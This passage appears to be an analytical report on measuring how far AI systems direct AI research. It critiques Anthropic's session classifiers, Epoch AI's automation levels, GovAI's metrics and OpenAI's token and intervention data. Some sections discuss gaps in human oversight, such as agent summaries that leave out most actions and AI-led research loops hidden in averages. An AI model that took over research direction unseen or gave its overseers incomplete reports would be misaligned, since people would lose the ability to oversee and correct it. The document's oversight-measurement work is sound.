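The user's share of planning decisions is still a count, so it gives the choice of problem the same weight as the choice of how many runs to do. If the researcher told the agent to pick the strangest result of the week and test it in a way she specified in detail, she would make three of the four planning decisions, slightly more than the average user, although the agent chose the question. The share also depends on how finely the classifier divides decisions. If it listed the choice of three rates and the choice of three repetitions separately, her share in the open-ended session would fall from 25% to 20%.

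The line between planning and execution is also harder to draw in research than in ordinary programming. Under Anthropic's definition, choosing which command to run is an execution decision, but a command that starts a training run also sets the learning rate, the amount of data and the length of training. An agent that chooses these settings is designing the experiment. Claude makes 80% of execution decisions, and some of those could be research decisions.

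Claude's own questions also make it hard to tell who planned a session. In a separate sample of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the most common reason for Claude to stop work, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A user who picks one makes a planning decision, but from options Claude wrote. A user who always accepts the recommended option could look like the planner of the whole session.

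The main report also gives one pair of shares for all seven months, so it doesn't show whether people were giving up planning decisions as the models improved. It leaves out non-interactive use, in which Claude runs without a person taking part, though Anthropic acknowledges that this is "a substantial share of activity". An agent that follows a standing instruction to find and investigate odd results would probably fall outside the sample. Counting non-interactive sessions could lower people's 70% share of planning decisions considerably. For example, if these sessions were a quarter of the total and people made only 10% of the planning decisions in them (both figures are invented), the overall share would be 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 10% = 55%.

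### Expertise and the length of the leash

Claude also rates how expert the user seems at the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gives directions, what the user asks it to verify, and whether the user more often corrects Claude or is corrected by it. The rating depends on the task rather than the user's job title, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the case it gets wrong.

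A prompt in a typical novice session leads to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert session. Much of that gap arises because experts do different work. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over four steps, that compounds to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times before the controls.

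The number of actions per prompt is an ambiguous sign of who is in charge, because it rises both with the user's expertise and when the user gives up control. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. A high average among a company's researchers might therefore mean that they are very good or that they have stopped planning.

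Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if a classifier judges that the user achieved the goal and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. Novice sessions met that standard 15% of the time, and sessions rated intermediate or higher met it 28% to 33% of the time. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% without writing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

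Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, which addresses the possibility that experts choose easier tasks. But the expertise and success ratings come from the same transcript, so if a session goes badly and Claude has to keep correcting the user, the user will look less expert. Rating expertise from the opening message alone, before anything has succeeded or failed, would reduce this problem.

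Anthropic suggests watching how the value of expertise changes. If novices begin to succeed as often as experts, models may have started to supply the judgement that users now bring. This would be a useful indirect sign for AI research as well, since nobody has to judge who made each decision. But the gap could also close because the tools became easier to use, or because experts moved on to harder problems.

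### What the telemetry check covers

Claude Code automatically records telemetry, such as whether a session added or deleted any lines of code. Anthropic compared the classifier's labels with this telemetry because it didn't come from a language model. More than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes.

That is good evidence that the classifier can tell coding from other work, though weaker than it sounds, because most Claude Code sessions probably change some code, so even a careless classifier would be right much of the time. The figure also doesn't show how many sessions with code changes received some other label.

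The telemetry check doesn't test the planning and execution shares, because the telemetry is the same whether the user dictated a change or Claude thought of it. It doesn't record expertise or whether the change was any good. Anthropic also compared its classifiers with a strong reference model, which agreed on the majority of sessions, but they could still have disagreed on nearly half.

Anthropic explains that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. That is reasonable for labels from outsiders, but the person who ran the session is better placed to judge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has shown that such people can help test a model's judgements. In its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own Claude Code tasks would have taken without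 AI, and one estimated eight more from the finished work. A model that made the same estimates from the transcripts was typically within a factor of two to three of the human figures. Anthropic could similarly ask a random sample of users, right after a session, to say who chose the goal and the approach.

Outsiders could also test the classifier on public logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories, including those that Baumann and colleagues collected. Anthropic already uses paraphrased sessions from Baumann and colleagues' collection to illustrate its expertise and success ratings. If careful readers labeled who made each decision in a few hundred of the public sessions, outsiders could measure how often Claude agrees with them.

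### Running time, approvals and interruptions

Researchers can measure some signs of an agent's independence without a classifier. For its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked between starting and stopping, whether the user had turned on automatic approval of its actions, and how often the user interrupted it.

The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. People may have come to trust the tool or given it more ambitious tasks. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to ordinary work. Running time is a poor measure of autonomy because a faster model,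 or one that splits a job among several helpers, finishes the same work sooner.

Experienced users both approve actions automatically and interrupt more often than beginners. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic thinks people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong.

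The explanation is plausible, but experienced users may have been different from the start. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to supervise Claude less and given it harder tasks from the beginning. Following the same people over time would help separate learning from selection.

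Interruptions can rise while people hand over more control, so a fall in interruptions is equally hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This drop has at least three possible explanations.

Claude may have been doing better work, leaving less to correct. Its success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which supports this explanation, but Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

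People may instead have come to trust Claude and moved their checking to the end. An intervention count would miss this kind of supervision.

Approval can become a habit, and people may have stopped paying attention. On a conference panel with two Anthropic employees (AI Engineer, 2026), Cat Wu recalled reading every permission request and often rejecting actions, then stepping back with successive models. A colleague had almost forgotten the approval clicks. Wu credited better models, and that may well be right, but the logs would look the same if users had just grown tired of clicking.

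Checking at the end also works only if people look at what the agent did, and they often read only its closing summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with the actions in 5,851 real sessions. The summaries covered about one action in eleven, and a reader could recover roughly a fifth of the action log from the summary alone. The figures were no better for sessions that later needed human correction. A summary can leave out routine steps without harm, but a user who relies on it is unlikely to notice an unusual step.

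Even asking an agent to check its work may not be a sign that a developer is careful. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) followed experienced developers as they worked with an agent on website code. The kinds of developer who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing it themselves, though in a transcript they would look like the most careful users.

An analyst could separate these explanations by looking at how often people had to undo or repair work from sessions without interventions. If they rarely had to, either Claude had improved or the checking at the end was good enough. If repairs became more common as interventions fell, that would point to inattention.

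Anthropic also used Claude to judge human involvement in a sample of nearly a million tool calls from its API. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87% of the calls that served simple goals and 67% of those that served complex ones. A manual check found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits. The estimate that people make 70% of planning decisions comes from a different classifier and product, but if that classifier also overstates human involvement, the true share is lower.

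### Consequential tasks on Claude.ai

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study its usage data, according to its *Enabling independent research*, published in August. The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the groups received only totals. Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no other say in them. One of the groups, METR, had not finished its study of time saved in Claude Code when Anthropic announced the project.

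*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford group's results from 249,834 Claude.ai conversations held between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The sample excludes Claude Code and business customers, so the study measures who leads in chat. Its results are useful for comparison with the agent sessions but can't confirm what Anthropic found there.

Claude rated the stakes of each task on four levels, based on how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how bad a mistake would be. It rated 20% of tasks ephemeral, 24% operational, 44% consequential and 12% high-stakes. Consequential tasks include a client email that needs careful wording, and high-stakes ones include a contract with legal liability. Legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes conversations, at about 24%.

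Anthropic summarised this as over half of Claude conversations involving people "delegating consequential tasks to AI", which overstates the result in two ways. The percentages exclude the 34% of conversations in which Claude found no task with clear stakes. With those included, about 37% of conversations were consequential or higher. The question also concerned the stakes of the task, not how much of it the person delegated. Someone who asks Claude to explain a clause before negotiating a contract has a high-stakes task but may have delegated none of it.

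Shao and colleagues measured control over the work on a five-level scale, from AI working alone to complete human involvement. They report that the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, and that the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%. The AI was most independent in making presentations (58.7%) and converting documents (53.3%), and had very little independence in personal medical guidance (4.9%).

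The medical figure looks odd, since the person asking usually depends on Claude for the expertise. The classifier's wording probably explains it. The label is "human leads, AI assists", but the definition given to Claude was "AI agent requires human input to successfully complete the task." A patient has to describe the symptoms, so the conversation fits the definition even if Claude decides which possibilities to consider and what to do next. Much of the 72% may consist of conversations in which the human mainly supplied facts rather than led.

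Other results from the study support the idea that people often leave the approach to Claude. In 41% of conversations users asked for the entire output at once, and most gave vague, high-level goals. Shao and colleagues say this suggests a habit of autonomous delegation. But users significantly reworked Claude's output in 60% of consequential conversations, and the share who used it unchanged fell from 21% for ephemeral tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones. High-stakes conversations were also nearly twice as long as ephemeral ones. The figures on reworking are better evidence of human involvement than the 72%, because they are based on what people did with the output.

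The validation was weak. For each question, the researchers labelled ten conversations from the public WildChat collection, and Claude Haiku 4.5 initially matched their labels 56% of the time. They then revised the wording until it matched on all ten. Because they used the same ten conversations to revise and test each question, the final score doesn't measure accuracy on new conversations. Even ten correct answers on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%. A further run on 10,000 WildChat conversations tested only whether the answers were spread across the categories.

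Anthropic says that WildChat contains more casual and creative use than its own traffic, and that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that Claude will make a judgement about every conversation if a question demands one, even with little to go on. The Stanford data show signs of this. Claude found no task with clear stakes in 34% of conversations, yet it assigned a level of human control over "completing the task" to 98%.

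### Direction that never reaches the log

People often make the largest decisions before a session begins. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of developers did a task without an agent when that would be faster or easier, and 51% did so when they wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill. Those tasks don't appear in session logs. If a research team spends a week arguing about which experiment matters most and then gives the agent a two-line instruction, the team has directed the work closely, but the log shows only those two lines of the team's direction. A classifier may then credit Claude with choices that came from the team's discussion, especially if the agent reads them from a file that the transcript doesn't include.

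The opposite mistake, crediting the user with another model's planning, is just as easy to make. In the same study, 41% of developers used different models for different stages of the work, such as planning and implementation. Suppose the researcher asks one model what to test and pastes its answer into Claude Code. The session then opens with precise, expert-looking instructions from the user. Claude would credit her with nearly all the planning decisions and might raise its estimate of her expertise, although the ideas came from another model.

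Agents can make even the copying unnecessary. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described writing specifications, passing them through other agents, and having the last one write the prompt that launches the coding agent. That prompt appears in the coding agent's session where the user's message would be. METR warns that in its own staff's transcripts, a message from one agent to another may look exactly like something a person typed. It checked 100 supposedly human messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious errors, so the problem was small among seven people in January 2026. The problem will grow as more agents start other agents. It inflates the share of planning credited to people, because the classifier can only choose between Claude and the user. A company could remove much of the confusion for its own tools by recording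 which program or person started each session.

Session logs also mostly leave out people's judgement of the results. Anthropic can't observe whether anyone used or discarded the code from a session. METR's model processed each transcript separately, so it missed cases where someone undid the work in a later session, and it tended to count a task as successful when the user left without complaining. In research, a colleague may spot a flaw in the plot a week later, but the session would still count as a verified success if the script ran, the tests passed and the researcher thanked the agent.

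Deciding what counts as a result is part of directing research, and it may be the part that people keep longest. If they make these decisions mostly in meetings and reviews, session labels will show AI taking over sooner than it does. The sessions may look the same if people have stopped making these decisions. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst would have to follow a whole project, from the discussion that started it to the decision to believe or discard the finding. Anthropic can link a user's Claude Code sessions, which would be a start, but it cannot reliably link the separate requests that other companies' agents send through its API.

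## Task lists and automation scales for AI research: proposals by GovAI and Epoch AI

Session logs leave out whatever people decide away from the agent. An analyst can avoid that gap by listing the tasks involved in the research and judging how much of each one AI now does. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, attempts such a list for AI research and development (R&D) in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Three months earlier, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) wrote *Measuring AI R&D Automation* for GovAI, an institute for research on AI governance. They instead proposed 14 metrics, such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes on computing.

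### Why O\*NET is too coarse

The Economic Index matches conversations to O\*NET tasks. In that database, the occupation closest to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software." As Epoch AI points out, this task covers almost everything an AI engineer does, and nearly all the others are just as vague.

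This one entry would cover the researcher's decision to investigate her model's drop in arithmetic, her design of the nine training runs, and an agent's repair of the run that crashed. An analyst who sorted a company's logs by O\*NET task could therefore find no change as agents moved from writing scripts to choosing experiments.

Epoch AI wants a finer list mainly for forecasting. Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research usually extrapolate trends in things that are easy to measure, such as computing power or METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The benchmarks behind such trends don't cover much of the job. A model that can fine-tune a small language model may still be unable to coordinate five projects across a million lines of code with no clear test of success. A task list would at least let forecasters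 see which parts of the job a rising score doesn't measure.

### Six phases and more than sixty tasks

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled the list from published work and brainstorming, and grouped its more than sixty tasks into six phases. Epoch AI published their post in a newsletter that carries its writers' views, not the organisation's. The descriptions below follow OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which applies the list to how OpenAI's researchers use agents. The examples are invented.

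| Phase | What it covers | In the arithmetic investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Whether the drop is worth investigating |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Which cause to test, and at which learning rates |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the training script |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Restarting the crashed run |
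| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployed systems, outside research | Concluding that the learning rate is not to blame |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Telling the team to look at the data next |

Each phase has subcategories. "Run" divides into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware working, and keeping models available to users. Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. They also made finer divisions among tasks that need research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will manage them. They considered organising the list by stage of model development instead, but tasks such as writing experiment code would then have appeared several times.

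### The scale from 0 to 5

Epoch AI rates each task by how much current AI systems automate it. Other researchers and companies call the six ratings automation levels, or AL0 to AL5. The invented examples in the table all concern the same judgement task, choosing the next experiment.

| Level | Epoch AI's definition | Choosing the next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher decides after talking to colleagues |
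| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy for lookups or brainstorming, but the work doesn't change | She has a chatbot list common causes, then chooses as she would have anyway |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | An agent summarises past runs; she checks the summary and decides |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person still makes the calls | An agent drafts three experiments; she picks one and changes its design |
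| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks for the most informative experiment; the agent chooses and designs it, and she approves |
| 5, autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | The agent chooses and starts the experiment; she reads about it afterwards |

A higher rating on this task means that people have handed over the decision, whereas on most other tasks it means they have handed over work. An agent that writes training scripts with no supervision gets a 5 for that task even if people choose every question it works on. An analyst therefore needs to know which task a rating belongs to before using it to judge who directs the research.

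Level 4 covers both a researcher who rejects half of the agent's proposals and one who has approved every proposal for a month without reading any. A person approves the output in both cases, but only the first researcher is clearly still directing the work. A record of how often people change or refuse the agent's choices would help to separate the two cases.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, uses a scale that gives more weight to who sets the goals. At its fourth level, AI works independently towards objectives set by people, and at its fifth, AI also identifies the research objectives. An agent that monitors training runs without supervision could reach Epoch AI's top level but not the top level of this scale. Because the same number means different things on the two scales, ratings from different companies are comparable only if the companies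 use the same definitions.

Nine of the model's core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task, and the team then agreed on a level for each. The team gave a 4 to experimentation and monitoring, and to deployment engineering. It gave a 2 to architecture design and to learning algorithm design, and no contributor rated either above 3. The other seven kinds of task got a 3. These ratings are one team's opinions of its own work, but they agree with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them in choosing goals.

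### Why one overall figure can hide a handover

A company could publish the share of its research tasks that AI leads. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which treats automation levels as a measure of who sets the direction of research, objects that this figure can conceal a closed loop, a line of research in which AI leads every task. Suppose a company has ten lines of research, each with the six phases, and AI leads 12 of the 60 phases, or 20%. Those 12 could be the "build" and "run" phases of six lines in which people make all the choices, or they could be all six phases of two lines, from picking the question to reporting the answer.

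As a remedy, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes reporting the levels for each category of task and flagging any line of research that AI leads throughout. According to the paper, Anthropic has so far published only aggregate shares. A California state agency has recommended making such reports compulsory.

An average over the whole list has a similar flaw. Suppose the list has 60 tasks and AI leads 57 of them, or 95%, while people keep the three that settle what to study. If AI took over those three, the figure would rise by only five points, although people would have given up control of the agenda. The earlier rise from 40 tasks to 57 would have added 28 points without changing who set the agenda.

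### Sorting a company's own logs by task

Epoch AI suggests that companies classify their internal usage logs by task, much as Anthropic's Clio system sorts conversations, with categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". These categories would show which tasks researchers use AI for, but a second label would be needed to show how much of the work they delegate. For example, a log in the "deciding" category could record a researcher asking for ideas and rejecting them all, or an agent choosing the experiment by itself.

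Logs also can't show which tasks deserve the lowest ratings. If a team chooses its experiments in a meeting without AI, no log records the choice, so tasks at level 0 are missing from the data. If logs about deciding grew from 1% to 3% of the total, researchers might be delegating more choices, or they might be making the same choices as before with a chatbot open. To tell which, the company would need to know how many such decisions it made in total, with and without AI.

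Denain, Kwon and Ho call their ratings "quite subjective" and would welcome better methods, such as companies' internal benchmarks. They also warn that AI systems may make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, which a task list based on how people work would miss. For example, human researchers need memos summarising key takeaways, but AI systems might exchange results in some other way. The memo task could then stay at level 0 permanently because nobody writes memos any more, lowering the average even as automation increased.

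They plan to update the list with new tasks, sharper descriptions and new ratings. This should keep the list accurate, but it makes trends harder to measure, because adding ten tasks that AI does badly would lower the average even if AI had not changed. To compare two dates, an analyst needs a task basket, a fixed list rated again each time, and has to rate any revised list at both dates before switching to it.

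### GovAI's metrics

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics rather than rating tasks. They looked for quantities that should change as automation spreads and that might compensate for each other's weaknesses. Seven of the metrics bear on who does or directs the research. The others mostly concern what models can do in tests and how well people oversee them. The last column of the table, which is not theirs, assesses what each metric shows about who decides.

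| Metric | What a company would record | Objection that Chan and colleagues foresee | Would it show AI taking over decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff views | Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up each kind of task | Estimates may not match output | Only if the survey covers decisions |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Researchers may play down AI's part | Yes, for the decisions covered |
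| Researcher time | Share of time on each activity, from tracking software | Misses thinking away from the screen | Barely |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers, by team | Hiring also follows funding and strategy | Late, if at all |
| Compute use | Computing power spent on training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Also depends on efficiency and markets | No |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of R&D spending | Also rises with bigger training runs | No |
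| Permission lists | Actions AI may take, and the approval each needs | Practice may differ from the rules | Yes, for formal authority |

Capital share is the easiest to calculate, since companies already track R&D spending for budgets and taxes:

capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100.

A company's capital share should rise as AI does more of the work, because money moves from salaries to computing. But a company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%, and doubling its computing budget to train a larger model would raise the share to 89% with no change in who does what. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share alongside the breakdown of compute use, which would separate the cost of training from the cost of running AI agents. Even then, the figures would not show whether those agents were following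 detailed orders or choosing their own experiments.

The time-tracking metric should detect a change in who does the work. Software would sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting an agent and reviewing its output. A large shift from coding to reviewing would be strong evidence of automation. Automation of decisions would be harder to detect, because decisions take little time. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers described forming hypotheses as fast and implementing them as slow, and considered both crucial. If someone spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and two hours choosing what to test, handing over the coding frees half the week, while handing over the choice frees a twentieth. Ordinary variation between projects could easily hide a change that small.

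Headcount may be a poor measure of how much research AI has automated. Chan and colleagues expect people to become more valuable as AI takes over the tasks around them, so long as some step still needs a person. A company could keep hiring while AI did most of the work, because each researcher would be directing more of it. Cuts might come only once AI could also provide the direction, and by then they would be of little use as a warning.

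### Asking who made the decision

The survey on high-stakes decisions comes closest to measuring who directs the research. Each time a company launches a training run, divides computing power among teams or decides to deploy a model, the people responsible would say what AI contributed. The answer options include generating the proposals they chose from, supplying analysis, and making recommendations they adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial AI was and describe how they oversaw it.

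When Claude offers several approaches and the user picks one, the session can be labeled as the user's decision, whereas in the survey the user would report that AI wrote the options. The survey would also cover decisions that people make in meetings. However, it could miss the hundreds of small choices about which result to follow up, which can change the direction of research even though none may be large enough to need a sign-off.

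Chan and colleagues rate the survey's feasibility as low to moderate, because each company must first define which decisions count, but they still list it among the most feasible ways to start tracking oversight. They consider the data highly sensitive because it could reveal company strategy, so they propose that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Companies would also collect most of the other metrics, though outsiders could estimate headcount and compute use from public sources and build the surveys and time-tracking tools.

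Chan and colleagues note that a company collecting its own figures could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent organisations run the surveys or check the results. Definitions may also differ between companies. Many of the metrics record automation that has already happened, so there may be little time left to act once they look worrying. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that Chan and colleagues give no clear cut-off for excessive automation, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its own published metrics would trigger limits.

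Chan and colleagues also foresee the problem with averages. AI could do nearly all of the work while one human activity, such as setting the overall direction, still limits the pace of research. Automating that activity could greatly speed up progress but barely change the metrics.

Epoch AI's list lets an analyst look at that activity separately if someone publishes the ratings task by task. But a single rating for "deciding what experiment to run next" is an opinion about a whole company's practice. GovAI's survey would collect evidence about individual decisions, though only the biggest ones. A company could combine the two approaches by randomly sampling the choices its teams made under "decide" and "design" each month, including those made without AI, and asking the people who made them the survey's questions.

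## OpenAI's classification of its own researchers' agent use

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published a report on how its researchers use coding agents such as Codex. It sorted its internal agent logs by research task, roughly as Epoch AI had suggested, using Epoch AI's six phases to classify the agents' output. A model judged how often the agents succeeded and how often a researcher stepped in.

OpenAI says in the report that it has reached a goal it announced the previous autumn, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes that as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with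 less supervision. The main difference between the two goals is who directs the research, so a good measure of progress from one to the other would have to capture changes in who directs it.

### Output tokens by phase of research

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Output tokens are the ones the model writes, whether as prose, code or commands. OpenAI classified its researchers' agent tokens by phase and compared the totals from January to August 2026.

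Every category grew, including code for research and infrastructure, which was the largest in January. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs also increased notably. High-level planning remained "a minimal fraction" of the agents' output.

OpenAI also has evidence from sources other than a classifier that researchers' use of agents for technical help grew. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments reported falling attendance in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Agents are probably now giving help that colleagues used to give one another.

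OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so some of the code and monitoring comes from people whose jobs don't include choosing experiments. Use is also very uneven. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 worth of input and output tokens a day at list prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. Shares of all tokens therefore mostly describe the heaviest users.

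### Why planning takes so few tokens

Kahn reports the planning result as a minimal share of "the work researchers hand off", but the result is a share of tokens, which doesn't measure the share of work, let alone the share of decisions. Choosing an experiment may take a few sentences, while writing its code takes thousands of lines.

One example is the version of the arithmetic investigation in which the agent picks its own problem from the week's results. The token counts below are invented.

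| What the agent does | Phase | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the drop in arithmetic as the result to explain | Decide | 400 |
| Suspects the learning rate and plans three rates, three runs each | Design | 600 |
| Writes the scripts for training and plotting | Build | 60,000 |
| Starts nine runs, watches them and repairs the one that crashes | Run | 25,000 |
| Plots the results and rules out the learning rate | Analyse | 12,000 |
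| Chooses to look at the data next | Decide | 200 |
| Reports to the team | Communicate | 1,800 |
| **Total** | | **100,000** |

The agent makes every decision, but planning accounts for only 1,200 of the 100,000 tokens, or 1.2%. If the researcher had made those three choices and typed them in, her words would have been input, and planning would have been 0% of the agent's output. Handing all direction to the agent therefore raises the planning share by about one percentage point, and both figures would count as a minimal fraction.

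The share can even rise when the agent has less control. Suppose the researcher asks the agent for ten possible experiments, receives 5,000 tokens of suggestions, rejects them all and specifies her own. Planning is then 4.8% of the agent's output, four times as much as when the agent was in charge.

Monitoring has the opposite problem. An agent that checks a training run every ten minutes for a day and writes 300 tokens each time produces 43,200 tokens, even if nothing goes wrong and it makes no decisions. That is 36 times as many tokens as the planning in the example used. Growth in monitoring may simply mean longer runs or more frequent checks.

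A constant share can also hide a large increase. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex use, that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Suppose one researcher's agents went from a million tokens a month to 50 million while planning stayed at 1%. Planning tokens would rise from 10,000 to 500,000, enough for about eight investigations like the one above in the first month and over 400 in the last. Much of the growth probably went into longer pieces of work, so the number of decisions may not have grown as fast. But "every category grew" matters more for the question of direction than "planning stayed minimal", and reporting the number of planning requests would make it more useful.

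Those counts would also need careful interpretation. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for work inside OpenAI. If a researcher used to ask ChatGPT what to try next and now asks Codex, the agent data gains planning tokens even though the researcher hasn't delegated anything new.

The result also depends on how the classifier divides the logs. If it gives each session a single label, the whole investigation in the table counts as building, and the agent's planning isn't recorded. Labelling each message would record the planning, but as only 1.2% of the tokens. Anthropic's method of counting planning decisions in Claude Code would attribute all of the planning to the agent.

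### How often agents succeed, and how often people step in

OpenAI also used an "agentic classifier", presumably a model that can look for evidence instead of reading the log once, to judge whether the agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, then calculated how often the agent succeeded and how often the researcher intervened in each group.

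Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of the groups. Agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention. The hours are the estimated time a person would need. Kahn describes them as the time agents took, but an agent might finish much faster.

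This is the only intervention rate OpenAI states in the text, and it covers tasks of up to eight hours. The research intern is supposed to manage some tasks that would take a person a few days. If people have to step in on most of the successful shorter tasks, they probably do so at least as often on longer ones. OpenAI's definition allows for this because the intern works under human direction.

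The intervention rate is a better guide to human involvement than the token shares, but it still doesn't show who directs the work. The researcher who specifies nine training runs in detail may never need to intervene, although she made all the research decisions. The researcher who tells an agent to find out why arithmetic got worse might interrupt only to correct a file path, leaving the agent to choose what to test. The rate would be more informative if OpenAI separated corrections to the code from changes to the question or the experiment.

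### What the exclusions leave out

OpenAI calculated success only for tasks whose outcome it could establish, and excluded those the classifier marked as uncertain. This is sensible for judging whether a script runs, but it probably makes agents look better at research than they are, because the outcomes of research judgements are much harder to establish. It may take months, for example, to learn whether an agent picked the right experiment.

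Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the classifier is unsure about 40. If agents succeeded at 30 of the other 60, the published success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of the 40 excluded tasks succeeded. The published rate could also rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers delegate more open-ended work each month and more of the hardest tasks are excluded as a result.

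Removing uncertain cases could bias the intervention rate in either direction. A researcher who corrects an agent five times and then gives up may leave a log with no clear outcome, and excluding it makes people seem less involved. A researcher who starts an agent and never replies may also leave such a log, and excluding it has the opposite effect. The statement about interventions also covers only successful tasks, so it omits cases where the researcher intervened but the task still failed.

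OpenAI also dropped any point on the success graph with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 different users. The session minimum reduces noise, since even with 50 sessions and a 50% success rate, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. But long tasks are the most likely to fall below the minimum, particularly in the early months, so the graph may not cover a type of task until it has become common.

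The minimum number of users matters more for detecting AI-directed research. A team of 20 people could hand whole projects to agents and run thousands of sessions, but it would be too small to appear on the graph on its own. If its sessions were counted in a larger group, the average would obscure them. New ways of working usually start with a few enthusiasts, and the spending figures suggest that OpenAI has some. A rule meant to give early warning would have to cover the small groups that this minimum excludes. If publishing data on those groups would identify people, OpenAI could report it to a regulator in confidence.

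METR also found that a model's time estimates are typically off by a factor of two to three, which could move a two-hour task into the four-to-eight-hour group. Because people delegate many more short tasks than long ones, even a modest rate of such errors could put many easier tasks in the long group and make agents seem more capable than they are.

### How far anyone has checked the classifiers

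In its general notes on method, OpenAI explains that it uses "researcher" broadly and that its figures include most, but not all, use of coding agents. The notes give no rate of agreement with human labels and no error rates for either the phase labels or the success labels. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and acknowledges that measures of agents' success are "complex to develop and validate".

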